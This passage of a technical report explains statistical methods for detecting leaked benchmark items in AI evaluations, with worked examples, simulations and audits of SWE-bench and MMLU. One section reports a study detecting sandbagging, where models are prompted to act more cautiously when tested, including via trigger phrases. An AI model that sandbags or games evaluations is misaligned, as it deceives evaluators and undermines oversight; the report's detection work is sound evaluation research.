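−log L + λ × Σ |δ|

where L is the likelihood of the answers and λ sets the size of the charge. A shift that improves the fit by less than it costs becomes exactly zero, and the items with zero shifts serve as anchors. Analysts usually try a range of λ values and choose among them with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises the number of non-zero shifts. As λ approaches zero, the lasso solution approaches the minimum-L1 solution.

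The lasso penalty also shrinks the shifts it doesn't set to zero. Suppose an item has a slope of 1, its estimated shift has a standard error of 0.2, λ is 10, and the log-likelihood is close to a parabola. For a given scale, the lasso moves the estimated shift towards zero by λ times the estimate's variance, or 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 logits. A leak of 0.9 logits is then estimated as 0.5, and an estimate below 0.4 becomes zero.

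The penalty shrinks the estimated shifts of the leaked items, and part of what it removes is added to the exposed group's estimated ability. In the ten-item benchmark with three leaks, this λ gives an ability gap of 0.67 instead of 0.50. The lasso identifies the three leaked items but estimates their shifts as 0.83, 0.93 and 1.03, when the true values are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. Refitting without the penalty, with the other seven items as anchors, restores the gap of 0.50.

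The usual confidence intervals are still invalid after refitting, as Wallin and Huang point out. They treat the seven anchors as known in advance, but the lasso might have chosen different anchors with another sample of test-takers, which would have moved the scale and every shift. The intervals leave out this variation, so they are too narrow.

In the simplified calculation, the lasso gives a clean item a non-zero shift only if the item's estimate is more than 0.4 from zero. After refitting, the item's 95% interval extends 0.39 on either side of the estimate. Every clean item that the lasso wrongly selects therefore has an interval that excludes zero, so the interval doesn't help separate false flags from leaks.

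Wang, Liu and Harring (2023), in *Statistical Inference for the Penalized EM Algorithm to Test Differential Item Functioning*, propose a test for use after the lasso. It measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes as an item's shift moves away from zero. This slope should be close to zero for a clean item, but it is also affected by errors in the other parameters, which the penalty has biased. The test therefore subtracts the part of the slope that is predictable from the slopes for the other parameters. The remainder is barely affected by small errors in those parameters, and gives a valid p-value in large samples even if the lasso selected the wrong items. The lasso alone can flag the wrong items however many test-takers there are, unless a technical condition holds that is hard to check for DIF models.

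The choice of method can considerably change which items are flagged. Chen and colleagues looked for differences between men and women on 79 items of a personality questionnaire. Minimum-L1 flagged 25 items and the lasso flagged 27, but only 18 were on both lists. Chen and colleagues suggest investigating the items on both lists first.

Penalties are useful for an AI audit mainly because the statistical model can include several characteristics of the test-takers at once. An evaluator could enter release date, developer and size together and penalise the effect of each on every item. Robust scaling compares two groups, so it can't separate these effects. The characteristics must still vary independently in the data. If one developer released all the recent models, a penalty can't separate the developer's effect from that of the release date.

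### Purifying the anchor set

Purification starts with all the items, or a rough selection of them, as anchors and drops the flagged ones in rounds until the set stops changing. Halpin's simulation used it with the older methods. It works with almost any DIF test, including Mantel-Haenszel, which needs no 2PL fit and so has an advantage over robust scaling when there are too few models to fit the 2PL.

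The method works well when few items have shifted. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) planted DIF in 20% of the items on simulated tests of 20 or 40 items. After two-stage purification, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 4.3% to 4.6% of the unshifted items. On the most reliable tests, it detected 91% of the shifted items, up from 87% without purification.

The first round's scale is based on all the items, including the leaked ones. If a share e of equally discriminating items has leaked, and each leak adds Δ to the item's value, that scale is off by e × Δ. Every clean item then looks too hard for the exposed group by that amount. With a quarter of the items leaked and Δ = 1.5, the error is 0.375. For a standard error of 0.2, the cutoff is 0.39, so the first round wrongly removes nearly half of the clean items. The clean items that remain are mostly those whose estimation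 errors made them look easy, which biases the next round's scale too.

More test-takers make the first round worse by lowering the standard error. If it falls to 0.1, the cutoff falls to about 0.20, and the first round removes 96% of the clean items along with all the leaked ones, which may leave no anchors. Purification can therefore break down when around a quarter of the items are leaked, the figure that Halpin cites from earlier simulations. The exact point depends on the size of the leaks and the number of test-takers, unlike the limit of one half for robust scaling. If the shifts go in both directions, their effects on the first scale partly cancel, and purification can still work with more of them.

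One way to avoid running out of anchors is to keep a fixed share of the items. Zheng and Yang (2026) did this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* for five AI benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They grouped the models into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). The data covered 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark, far more than the public collections in the last section. Many of these models were related versions, so the researchers kept at most five models per family from any one owner.

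In each of three rounds, Zheng and Yang re-estimated the models' abilities from the current anchors and then measured how much each item favoured one model family over another. They kept the half of the items in each subject and difficulty band that showed the smallest differences between families. The differences partly reappeared when they repeated the analysis with models from other owners, so they weren't just noise. But the differences could also come from the families' training methods and strengths, and the procedure keeps half of the items even if most have leaked. Zheng and Yang therefore used the retained items as an alternative way to score the models and did not treat them as proven clean.

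### When nobody knows which models were exposed

Evaluators can't tell whether most commercial models have seen the benchmark. Wallin and colleagues use the 2PL with intercept shifts from the first section, but treat each test-taker's group as unknown and estimate it together with which items are shifted. Each group has its own mean and spread of ability, and a lasso penalty on the shifts fixes the common scale.

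The estimation alternates between two steps. First, the software uses the current estimates of the shifts to calculate the probability that each test-taker belongs to the deviant group. This probability is high for test-takers who do unexpectedly well on the shifted items. Then the software re-estimates the shifts and the other parameters, using these probabilities as weights. The output is a list of shifted items and a probability of group membership for each test-taker.

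The simulations resembled leaks more closely than the minimum-L1 simulations did. All the shifts were positive, between 0.5 and 1.5 logits, and affected 40% of the items. The method found about 95% of the shifted items on a 25-item test and over 99% on a 50-item test, and never flagged a clean item in the two-group settings. It was worse at sorting test-takers into groups. When half of them belonged to the deviant group, it misclassified 26% of test-takers with 25 items and 18% with 50. Even with the true parameter values, the error would have been about 25% and 17%, so it was mostly due to the limited information a short test provides about each person. AI benchmarks with hundreds of items should make the sorting easier, but the reported simulations had at least 1,000 test-takers, and few benchmarks have that many independent models.

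Wallin and colleagues applied the method to a university mathematics test, where the hidden group turned out to be people who ran out of time. The model assigned 26% of the examinees to this group, for whom the last seven of the 26 items were harder. An earlier study had reached a similar conclusion using a second version of the test, in which some of the same items appeared earlier.

Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019) analyzed the licensing exam from the first section, where some candidates had seen questions beforehand. They sorted both candidates and items into two classes, and their model included an advantage only when a candidate with advance knowledge met a leaked item. They didn't allow this advantage to be negative, which suits leaks. They also used response times, assuming that people answer faster when they have seen a question before, and found that this improved detection. For a language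 model, reasoning length might serve the same purpose, though a model can also reason briefly because an item is easy.

Two of the model's assumptions would be doubtful for AI. The first is that anyone with advance knowledge has seen all the leaked items, while a language model's training data may contain only some of them. The second is that every departure from the ordinary IRT model comes from advance knowledge. A group of language models trained mainly on code could look like a group that had seen the programming questions.

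Abilities that don't follow a bell curve can also produce a spurious second group, a real risk with language models. Wallin and Huang recommend comparing three fits: one with a single group, one whose groups differ only in ability, and one whose items also shift between groups. Only an improvement from the second fit to the third is evidence of DIF. The estimation can also get stuck at a poor solution, so the evaluator should run it from several starting values.

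### One suspect model

An evaluator may only want to know whether one new model's score is genuine. The 2PL can't be fitted to a single model's answers, but the evaluator can take item parameters estimated from other models' answers and test whether the new model's pattern of right and wrong answers is improbable for its ability. Psychometricians call this *person fit* and have long used it to look for exam fraud.

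A popular person-fit statistic, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

l = Σ [y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the predicted chance of a right answer. The evaluator then subtracts the value expected for a test-taker of that ability and divides by the standard deviation:

l_z = (l − E) / √V

E = Σ [p × log p + (1 − p) × log(1 − p)]

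V = Σ p × (1 − p) × [log(p / (1 − p))]²

A strongly negative l_z means that the model missed items it should have solved, solved items it should have missed, or both.

In an example test of six items with equal slopes, a model with ability 0 has a 90% chance of success on each of three easy items and a 10% chance on each of three hard ones. Any model that gets three of the six right has an estimated ability of 0, whichever three they are. At this ability, E is −1.95 and √V is 1.61.

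| Easy items solved | Hard items solved | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.63 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | −5.03 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | −9.42 | −4.6 |

All three models have the same score, but the last one solved two hard items and missed two easy ones. Either a leak of the hard items or an unusual set of skills would explain this.

Many analysts have compared l_z with a standard normal distribution. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) recounts, Snijders showed in 2001 that this comparison is wrong when the ability is an estimate, and derived a correction. Analysts can instead set the cutoff from the l_z values of real models.

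*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026, took that approach. The researchers wanted to detect sandbagging, in this case a model behaving more cautiously when tested. On 196 HarmBench items, they instructed models to be as cautious as possible on every item, only in each model's weakest harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Extra caution raises a HarmBench score, so its effect is similar to a leak's. The cutoff was −0.87, which 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below. On a standard normal distribution, it would have been −1.28.

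The statistic flagged 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those with extra caution on every item. A model that improves on every item looks like an ordinary model of higher ability. The researchers therefore also compared the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. This comparison flagged 84% of the runs with extra caution on every item. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind.

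The second check is less useful for leaks, because a new model may really be better than its predecessor. The first check should also work on a benchmark where only some items have leaked, but the experiment didn't test that. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also cautions that models following a prompt are probably easier to catch than models trained to behave differently. With a 10% false positive rate, a flag on a single model is weak evidence. If the models that supplied the item parameters had seen the same leaked items, those items will look easy and the tested model's success on them won't stand out.

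Person fit also doesn't identify the leaked items. The evaluator can list the hard items that the model solved, but a model with a 10% chance on each of 100 hard items will solve about ten of them without any leak. A list of suspected items from another source, such as a web search, allows a more powerful test. The evaluator estimates the model's ability from the remaining items and predicts its score on the suspected ones. If the model should have a 50% chance on each of 40 suspected items, its expected score is 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. A score of 30 would be more than three standard deviations too high.

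### Matching the method to the case

| Situation | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Two known groups, possibly with many large leaks | Robust scaling | At most half of the items shifted, or leaks of clearly different sizes |
| Known groups with few or balanced shifts, or several exposed groups | Minimum-L1 | Shifted items on one side have less than half of the total slope |
| Several model characteristics to separate | Lasso, followed by a test that allows for selection | Few shifts, and characteristics that vary independently |
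| Too few models for the 2PL, and few leaks | Mantel-Haenszel with purification | Well under a quarter of the items shifted the same way |
| Unknown exposure, many models | Latent groups | Few shifts, and no other cause for the hidden group |
| One suspect model | Person fit (l_z) | Item parameters from unexposed models, and only some items leaked |
| One suspect model and a list of suspected items | Actual against predicted score on the list | The remaining items are clean |

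## Deciding whether a flagged item was leaked

A flag means that an item behaved differently in two groups of models. A leak has this effect, but so do chance and ordinary differences in training, and some faulty items produce a similar pattern. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many flags to expect from other causes before looking for direct evidence of a leak.

### How many of the flags are leaks

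Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 items leaked to the exposed group, and the test flags 80% of the leaked items and, by chance, 5% of the clean ones. It then flags 24 leaked items and about 48 clean ones, so only a third of the flagged items are leaks.

Leaks make items easier for the exposed group, while chance makes clean items look easier or harder about equally often. So dropping the flagged items that look harder for that group removes about 24 false flags and almost no leaks. That leaves 48 items, half of them leaks. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of leaks.

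| Leaked items out of 1,000 | Leaks among all flagged items | Leaks among flagged items that became easier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 24% |
| 30 | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 78% |
| 300 | 87% | 93% |

A stricter cutoff flags fewer clean items but misses more leaked ones. A leak must shift an item by 2.8 standard errors for the 5% test to detect it 80% of the time. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the cutoff is 3.29 standard errors, and the test detects only 31% of leaks of that size. It would flag about nine of the 30 leaked items and one clean item.

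These figures assume that clean items differ between the groups only by chance. If another 100 items really differ for reasons unrelated to leaks, half in each direction, they add about 40 items to the list of easier ones, and the share of leaks on that list falls from 50% to 28%. Testing more models doesn't solve this, because it makes the unrelated differences easier to detect too.

### Language

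Translated benchmarks show how common such differences can be. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* gave about 100 language models the same questions from MMLU and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, in several languages. It used anchors to compare each item's difficulty with its difficulty in English, rather than tests that match groups on ability. The anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages.

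On average, 48.3% of the remaining MGSM items and 31.8% of the remaining MMLU items had DIF. Across languages, the share ranged from 34% to 63% on MGSM and from 21% to 69% (Swahili) on MMLU. The average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU, both larger than the 0.895 logits estimated for advance knowledge in the licensing exam, so a large shift doesn't prove that an item was leaked.

The percentages leave out the anchors, which were the most stable items. If no anchor had DIF, the shares of all items would be about 36% and 24%, still far more than chance would produce. The study gave the same group of models the test in different languages, so it doesn't measure how two developers' models differ on the same translated items. All of its models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters. But if one developer trained on much more Chinese text than another, a comparison on a Chinese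 translation will probably find DIF in many items.

An evaluator can test for this by repeating the comparison on the original English items. If an item is easier for the exposed models only in Chinese, the translation is a more likely explanation than a leak, unless only the Chinese version leaked.

### Several abilities in one score

Twelve of the 13 HarmBench flags from comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models disappeared once Stewart and colleagues matched the models within each type of request. They also found evidence that the three types of request don't measure a single ability. To get this evidence, which didn't depend on who developed each model, they hid a fifth of the answers, fitted IRT models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones.

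A model with a separate ability for each type of request predicted better than the best model with one ability in all five random splits of the data. Its log-loss was 0.258, compared with 0.322. Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the typical probabilities were 77% and 72%. Ability on copyright requests correlated at only 0.45 with ability on direct requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised, while refusing a dangerous request depends on how its developer trained it to respond.

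The choice of grouping affects which flags remain. When Stewart and colleagues grouped the items by subject instead, two flags remained, both on cybercrime items. An evaluator should choose the grouping before looking at the flags, because a fine enough grouping can remove almost any flag.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key can get an item flagged, even though it doesn't by itself cause DIF. Both groups are scored with the same key, so it should affect models of equal ability equally, but the item no longer fits the 2PL. On a multiple-choice item, weak models sometimes guess the keyed option, while strong models choose the correct one and are marked wrong. The success rate might fall from 25% for weak models to almost zero for strong ones. Two groups on different parts of this curve get different slopes and intercepts, and the Y value in robust scaling becomes erratic when the slope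 it divides by is close to zero.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this falling curve to find wrong keys. They analysed the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks with a four-parameter model:

P(correct) = floor + (ceiling − floor) × logistic(a × (ability − difficulty))

An item's floor is the success rate of very weak models, and its ceiling is the success rate of very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, and compared the log-likelihoods. If a ceiling of 0 fits better, the strongest models tend to give answers that differ from the key.

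Excluding ambiguous items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. A ceiling of 0 fitted better for 874 items in total, and 81% of those had a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the other items. For example, the reference answer to one item was that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Other errors came from mechanical labelling rules or were copied from older datasets.

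GPT-5.4 judged which keys were wrong after weighing the assessments of several strong models. The precision figures may therefore be too high, because the detector also relies on the output of strong models. The detector also can't tell a wrong key from a hard item on which strong models agree on a tempting wrong answer, so someone still has to read the item. But the method needs far fewer models than a leak audit does. With 29 models, 90% of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong keys, and with 15 models, 85% did.

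Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, score items without fitting an IRT model. For each pair of items, their method finds the non-decreasing curve that best predicts the answers to one item from the answers to the other. It takes the share of variance the curve explains, gives it the sign of the association between the two items, and averages these values over all of an item's pairs. A good item has a positive association with most of the others, because strong models tend to solve both, while an item with a wrong answer key has a weak or negative one.

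The probability that this score ranks a random item known to be bad as more suspicious than a random good one was 0.91 on a set of high-school mathematics questions, 0.87 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 0.86 on part of MMLU. The 2PL discrimination gave 0.71, 0.87 and 0.84, so the new score had a large advantage only on the high-school mathematics questions. The new score also performed well with just 50 models and 200 items.

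Hardy and colleagues point out that their score doesn't identify what is wrong with an item and isn't a test for DIF. A leaked item may get a bad score, because weak models that have memorised it succeed where stronger, unexposed models fail. No single statistic finds every kind of flaw. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues simulated items that stronger models were less likely to solve. IRT discrimination found these items, while the other statistics did about as well as chance. On nine real benchmarks, their statistics led reviewers to flawed questions with up to 84% precision.

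### Wrong keys that reveal a leak

A model that often agrees with wrong answer keys may have learned the benchmark's labels, because knowledge of the subject would lead it to a different answer. Agreement with correct keys is weaker evidence of a leak, since a strong model may answer those items correctly without having seen them.

Land and Bikel found one such case among six reward models, which score other models' responses by how good people would find them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. On 50 wrongly labelled items, a peer would agree with about 19 labels, with a standard deviation of 3.4 if the items were independent. Skywork's rate would give 39, almost six standard deviations higher. But items mislabelled by the same faulty rule aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than this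 suggests.

There was no comparable gap on factual multiple-choice questions. Skywork trained the model on 40 million pairs of responses drawn from public preference data, which may have included benchmark items. Skywork could also have tuned the model to the benchmarks. Either would compromise the items in the sense used here. The model may instead have innocently learned the same preference that led to the wrong labels, such as favoring a certain style of response. Skywork has not released the training data for this version, and Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

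### Searching for copies

The most direct confirmation of a leak is a copy of the item in the training data, but when the data are secret, the alternative is to search the web. The best search that Balepur and colleagues tested used Google, with GPT-5 as the judge. Its overall scores imply that it found about 56% of the copies and reported a copy for about 11% of the items where manual searches had found none.

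We can use these error rates to calculate how much a search adds to a flag. Half of the 48 flagged items are leaks. If all of the leaked items are online, along with 30% of the others, a match raises the probability of a leak from 50% to about 70%, and finding nothing lowers it to about 37%. An online copy explains DIF only if it appeared in time for the exposed models' training but too late for the reference models'.

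Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They classed 13.8% as contaminated, meaning that more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences and the exact correct answer appeared in the top five search results. The true share online is probably higher, because their search service, Tavily, agreed with human annotators on only 58% of items when Balepur and colleagues tested it with a different matching rule. The rates for single subjects are imprecise because each is based on only nine questions, so the highest, 67% in philosophy, represents six questions.

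### Asking the question another way

An evaluator can also write a twin of the flagged item that tests the same knowledge in different words. A model that has memorised the original should do worse on the twin.

Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 MMLU questions. One was a paraphrase, and the other described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and to 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. The largest falls by subject were 19.8 points, in law and ethics. The average fall is 7.0 points in the breakdown by model but 11.5 points in the breakdown by subject, so its exact size is uncertain.

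A model's score can fall on rewritten items for reasons other than memorisation. Working out an indirect description takes an extra step, which makes the question harder for every model, and automatic rewriting can introduce mistakes. GPT-4o also scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, which suggests that a model may have an advantage on items it rewrote.

The evaluator can use the reference models to correct for a twin that is harder than the original. Suppose the exposed models score 70% on the originals and 55% on the twins, while the reference models score 50% and 45%. The exposed models lost 15 points and the reference models lost 5, so about 10 points of the drop, or 0.45 logits, may come from exposure. The evaluator should have a different model write the twins and a person check that the answer is still right.

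This comparison works best for copies that a model has memorised word for word. Reworded copies can raise scores on other items almost as much, as Spiesberger and colleagues found on MBPP. A twin would also benefit from such a leak, so an equal score on the twin doesn't show that the original is clean. A completely new question is safer, but its difficulty will differ a little from the original's, so the evaluator needs many pairs.

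### Probing memory

Memory probes test whether a model can supply details that it could hardly know without having seen the item. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option of each MMLU question, told the model which answer was correct, and asked it to write the missing option. In a second task, they removed one long word from the question and asked the model to supply it. They counted an item as memorised if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option or gave the exact missing word.

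| Result | Average over six models |
|---|---|
| Exact wrong option | 14.2% |
| At least half of the wrong option | 45.8% |
| Exact missing word | 47.4% |
| Counted as memorised by either task | 72.5% |

The 72.5% is much too high to take as a leak rate. Reddy and Karmakar compared the missing-word results with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, about 0.002%. But language models learn to predict words from their context, so they can often fill the gap in a question they have never seen. They can also produce partial matches easily when the options resemble one another. Reproducing a long wrong option exactly is much better evidence of a leak.

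DeepSeek-R1 produced no exact match in either task but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to a distributed form of memory. But the model scored only 29.2% on the original questions, which is so low for a strong model that an error in reading its answers seems more likely. Running the same probe on newly written questions would help separate memory from guessing and reveal such errors.

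### How large a leak a probe can detect

Some probes give each item a score, such as the average probability that a model assigns to its words, and test whether a set of items scores higher than unseen text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found that these tests gave the correct outcome in only 201 of 335 evaluations. One method raised false alarms when the suspect items and the comparison text differed in ways unrelated to training. Another had too little statistical power for sets as small as a benchmark.

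Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how much power such a test can have. Let e be the gap between the mean scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. If a share α of the tested items leaked, their mean score shifts by α × e standard deviations. With m items, the standard error of that mean is 1/√m standard deviations, so the strength of the signal is

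α × e × √m

A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs a signal of 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.486. This gives the planning formula

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

There is a limit to how much a better test can raise the power. Shihab and colleagues define a separability ρ, which measures the distance between the whole distributions for seen and unseen items and is at least e. They prove that no test at the 5% level has power above 0.05 + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1). With 30 leaks in 1,000 items and ρ = 1, this limit is 65%.

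The estimate of e comes from training a small open model, Pythia-160M, on four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension questions and comparing it with the same model trained without them. The shift was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, and 0.44 for questions with shuffled words. Training on the answers alone produced no detectable shift.

In the benchmark with 30 leaks, α is 0.03. With exact copies, the test needs (2.486 / (0.03 × 1.01))², or about 6,700 items, but the benchmark has only 1,000. The DIF analysis has already produced a list of 48 items, half of them leaks, so α on that list is 0.5 and the test needs only about 25 items. Testing the 48 flagged items therefore works better than testing all 1,000, because flagging raises the share of leaks so much.

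| Type of copy | e | Smallest share detectable in 1,000 items | Power on all 1,000 items | Power on the 48 flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.01 | 7.8% | 25% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 11.2% | 16% | 78% |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | 17.9% | 11% | 45% |

The table assumes that the mean score of unseen items is known exactly. If the evaluator estimates it from n comparison items, 1/(1/m + 1/n) replaces m. With 48 comparison items, the power for exact copies falls from 97% to 80%, so a few hundred would be better. Unflagged items of the same subject and length could be used for comparison, since the DIF test missed only six leaks among more than 900 of them. A significant result shows that some of the flagged items leaked, but not which ones.

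The formula also underestimates how many items are needed when samples are small. Shihab and colleagues tried it in nine settings that passed their checks on the comparison text, and power was between 1% and 74% in all nine, instead of 80%. The number of items needed was typically about 1.7 times the formula's answer. Simulating the test with scores from known seen and unseen items worked better, giving a power of 79% to 92%.

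For a closed commercial model, an outside evaluator usually has no items that the model is known to have seen, and often no access to word probabilities. Then e is unknown, so a negative result could mean either a clean benchmark or a weak probe. The formula still gives the minimum e the probe would need, which is 0.72 on the 48 flagged items, slightly more than the value for paraphrases.

### Faulty tests and leaks in SWE-bench Verified

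An item can be both faulty and leaked. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each audited task.

The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one pylint task, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

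An over-strict test works much like a wrong answer key, because it fails a model that solves the task as described and passes one that has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark, but the knowledge gives it the same unfair advantage either way.

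A DIF analysis could flag such a task as easier for models with this knowledge. The knowledge is so valuable because the test is faulty. Finding the fault therefore doesn't rule out a leak, though a reviewer might think the fault alone explains the flag. An evaluator should record separately whether an item is faulty and whether it leaked.

The faults also change what a high score means. If the 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a clean model could solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. Some of the 82 may only be very difficult, so the actual maximum could be a little higher. The best published score had reached 80.9%.

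OpenAI then looked for direct evidence of leaks by having GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 had the description, the fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated the answers, and for the strongest cases another check confirmed that GPT-5 had not given away too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so the share that leaked is unknown.

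OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of leaks there. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its new audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, according to The Decoder. In one, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may have tests that are too lax, but when a model passes an over-strict test, it is worth checking whether the model remembers the original fix.

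## How many compromised items a model ranking can tolerate

Robust scaling that starts from the median keeps the error in the common scale finite until half the items are compromised. But that error can still be larger than the distance between two models. Models at the top of a benchmark are often close together, so far fewer leaks may be enough to swap their ranks.

### Counting items on a plain score

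In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 items, model A solves 144 (72%) and model B solves 140 (70%) when nothing has leaked. If items that B used to fail then leak to B alone, and B now solves them, four leaks produce a tie and a fifth puts B ahead. The ranking therefore changes after five compromised items (2.5% of the benchmark), whereas the scale breaks down at 100 (50%).

Real leaks will also include items that B could solve anyway, and those don't raise its score. If the leaks are random, B gains only 0.3 items per leak on average, so it needs about 17 leaks (8.5% of the benchmark) to gain five items. The actual gain varies by chance, and with exactly 17 random leaks, B overtakes A 62% of the time.

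In general, the number of leaked items that puts B ahead is about

n = (a − b + 1) / (q − p)

where a and b are the numbers of items that A and B solve without leaks, and p and q are B's success rates on the leaked items before and after the leak. On a large benchmark the 1 hardly matters, and the share of items needed is the gap in accuracy divided by q − p. A two-point gap then takes 2% of the items if B fails them all and 6.7% if they are random, however long the benchmark is.

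A leak doesn't always lead to a correct answer. The advantage estimated for the licensing exam, 0.895 logits, would raise a 70% success rate to only 85%. The last row of the table assumes that B has a 70% chance of answering each item correctly.

| Which items leak to B | Gain per leaked item | Leaks needed | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that B fails, always solved after the leak | 1 | 5 | 2.5% |
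| Random items, always solved after the leak | 0.30 | about 17 | 8.5% |
| Random items, with an advantage of 0.895 logits | 0.15 | about 33 | 16.5% |

If the same random share e of the items leaks to both models, and both then solve the leaked items equally often, the gap between the models shrinks from g to g × (1 − e). This is never negative, so the leak cannot reverse the ranking, although an audit that compares groups cannot detect it. A leak can reverse the ranking if one model is better than the other at exploiting the items it has seen.

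The order of A and B was doubtful to begin with. If the two models' answers were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 4.5 points, more than twice the gap. An evaluator should therefore check whether the ranking was statistically reliable before asking how many leaked items it can tolerate.

### When a biased scale reverses two groups

Leaks can also reverse a ranking when the evaluator places the two groups on a common ability scale. Robust scaling first fits each group separately, so an item that leaked to the whole exposed group doesn't raise any exposed model relative to the other exposed models. But if leaks inflate the scaling parameter, every exposed model moves up by the same amount relative to every reference model.

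Suppose the reference group is truly ahead by g. The groups stay in the correct order as long as the bias is smaller than g, and the same condition applies to any pair of models from different groups. The order within the exposed group stays the same unless some of its models saw more of the leaked items than others.

For the median, the largest bias that leaks in one direction can cause follows from the share leaked, e, and the standard error of an item, s. Setting that bias equal to g and solving for e gives the largest share that the order can tolerate:

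e = 1 − 1 / (2Φ(g/s))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With s = 0.2 and a gap of 0.1 logits, Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and the median tolerates about 28% leaked items. With a gap of 0.05 logits it tolerates 16.5%. The tolerance comes close to one half only for groups that are far apart, reaching 49% at a gap of 0.4 logits.

If each leak adds Δ, the mean is biased by e × Δ, so the order holds while the share of leaked items e is below g/Δ, where g is the gap between the models. For example, leaks that add 1.5 logits each reverse a gap of 0.1 once they affect 7% of the items. For robust scaling, the tolerated share follows from requiring the pulls of the clean and leaked items to cancel. The next table compares the three estimators for s = 0.2, slopes of 1 and groups with the same spread of ability.

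| Size of each leak (logits) | True gap (logits) | Mean | Median | Robust scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 7% | 28% | just under 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 3% | 16% | just under 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 17% | 28% | just under 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 8% | 17% | just under 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 33% | 36% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 17% | 20% | 25% |

Robust scaling loses most of its advantage over the mean when each leak adds only 0.3 logits, because most of the leaked items stay inside the cutoff. Leaks smaller than the gap between two models cannot reverse their order, even if every item has leaked. The main risk for robust scaling is therefore many mild leaks among closely ranked models.

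These figures assume many items, normally distributed errors and leaks of equal size. They also ignore the sampling error of the estimate, so each share in the table marks the point where the chance of a reversal reaches 50%. With 200 items and independent errors, the median has a standard error of about 0.02. To keep the chance of a reversal below 5%, the leaked share would have to stay under about 21% for the gap of 0.1 and under about 7% for the gap of 0.05.

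Having fewer models lowers the tolerance too. With 50 models per group, the item standard error is 0.44, and the median tolerates only 15% leaked items at a gap of 0.1.

A count of leaked items does not account for gains that spread to the rest of the benchmark. Olmo 3 gained 7.2 points on the MBPP items it had not trained on, more than three times the gap between A and B. A gain that large could reverse a close ranking without triggering any flags.

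### Training on whole tasks

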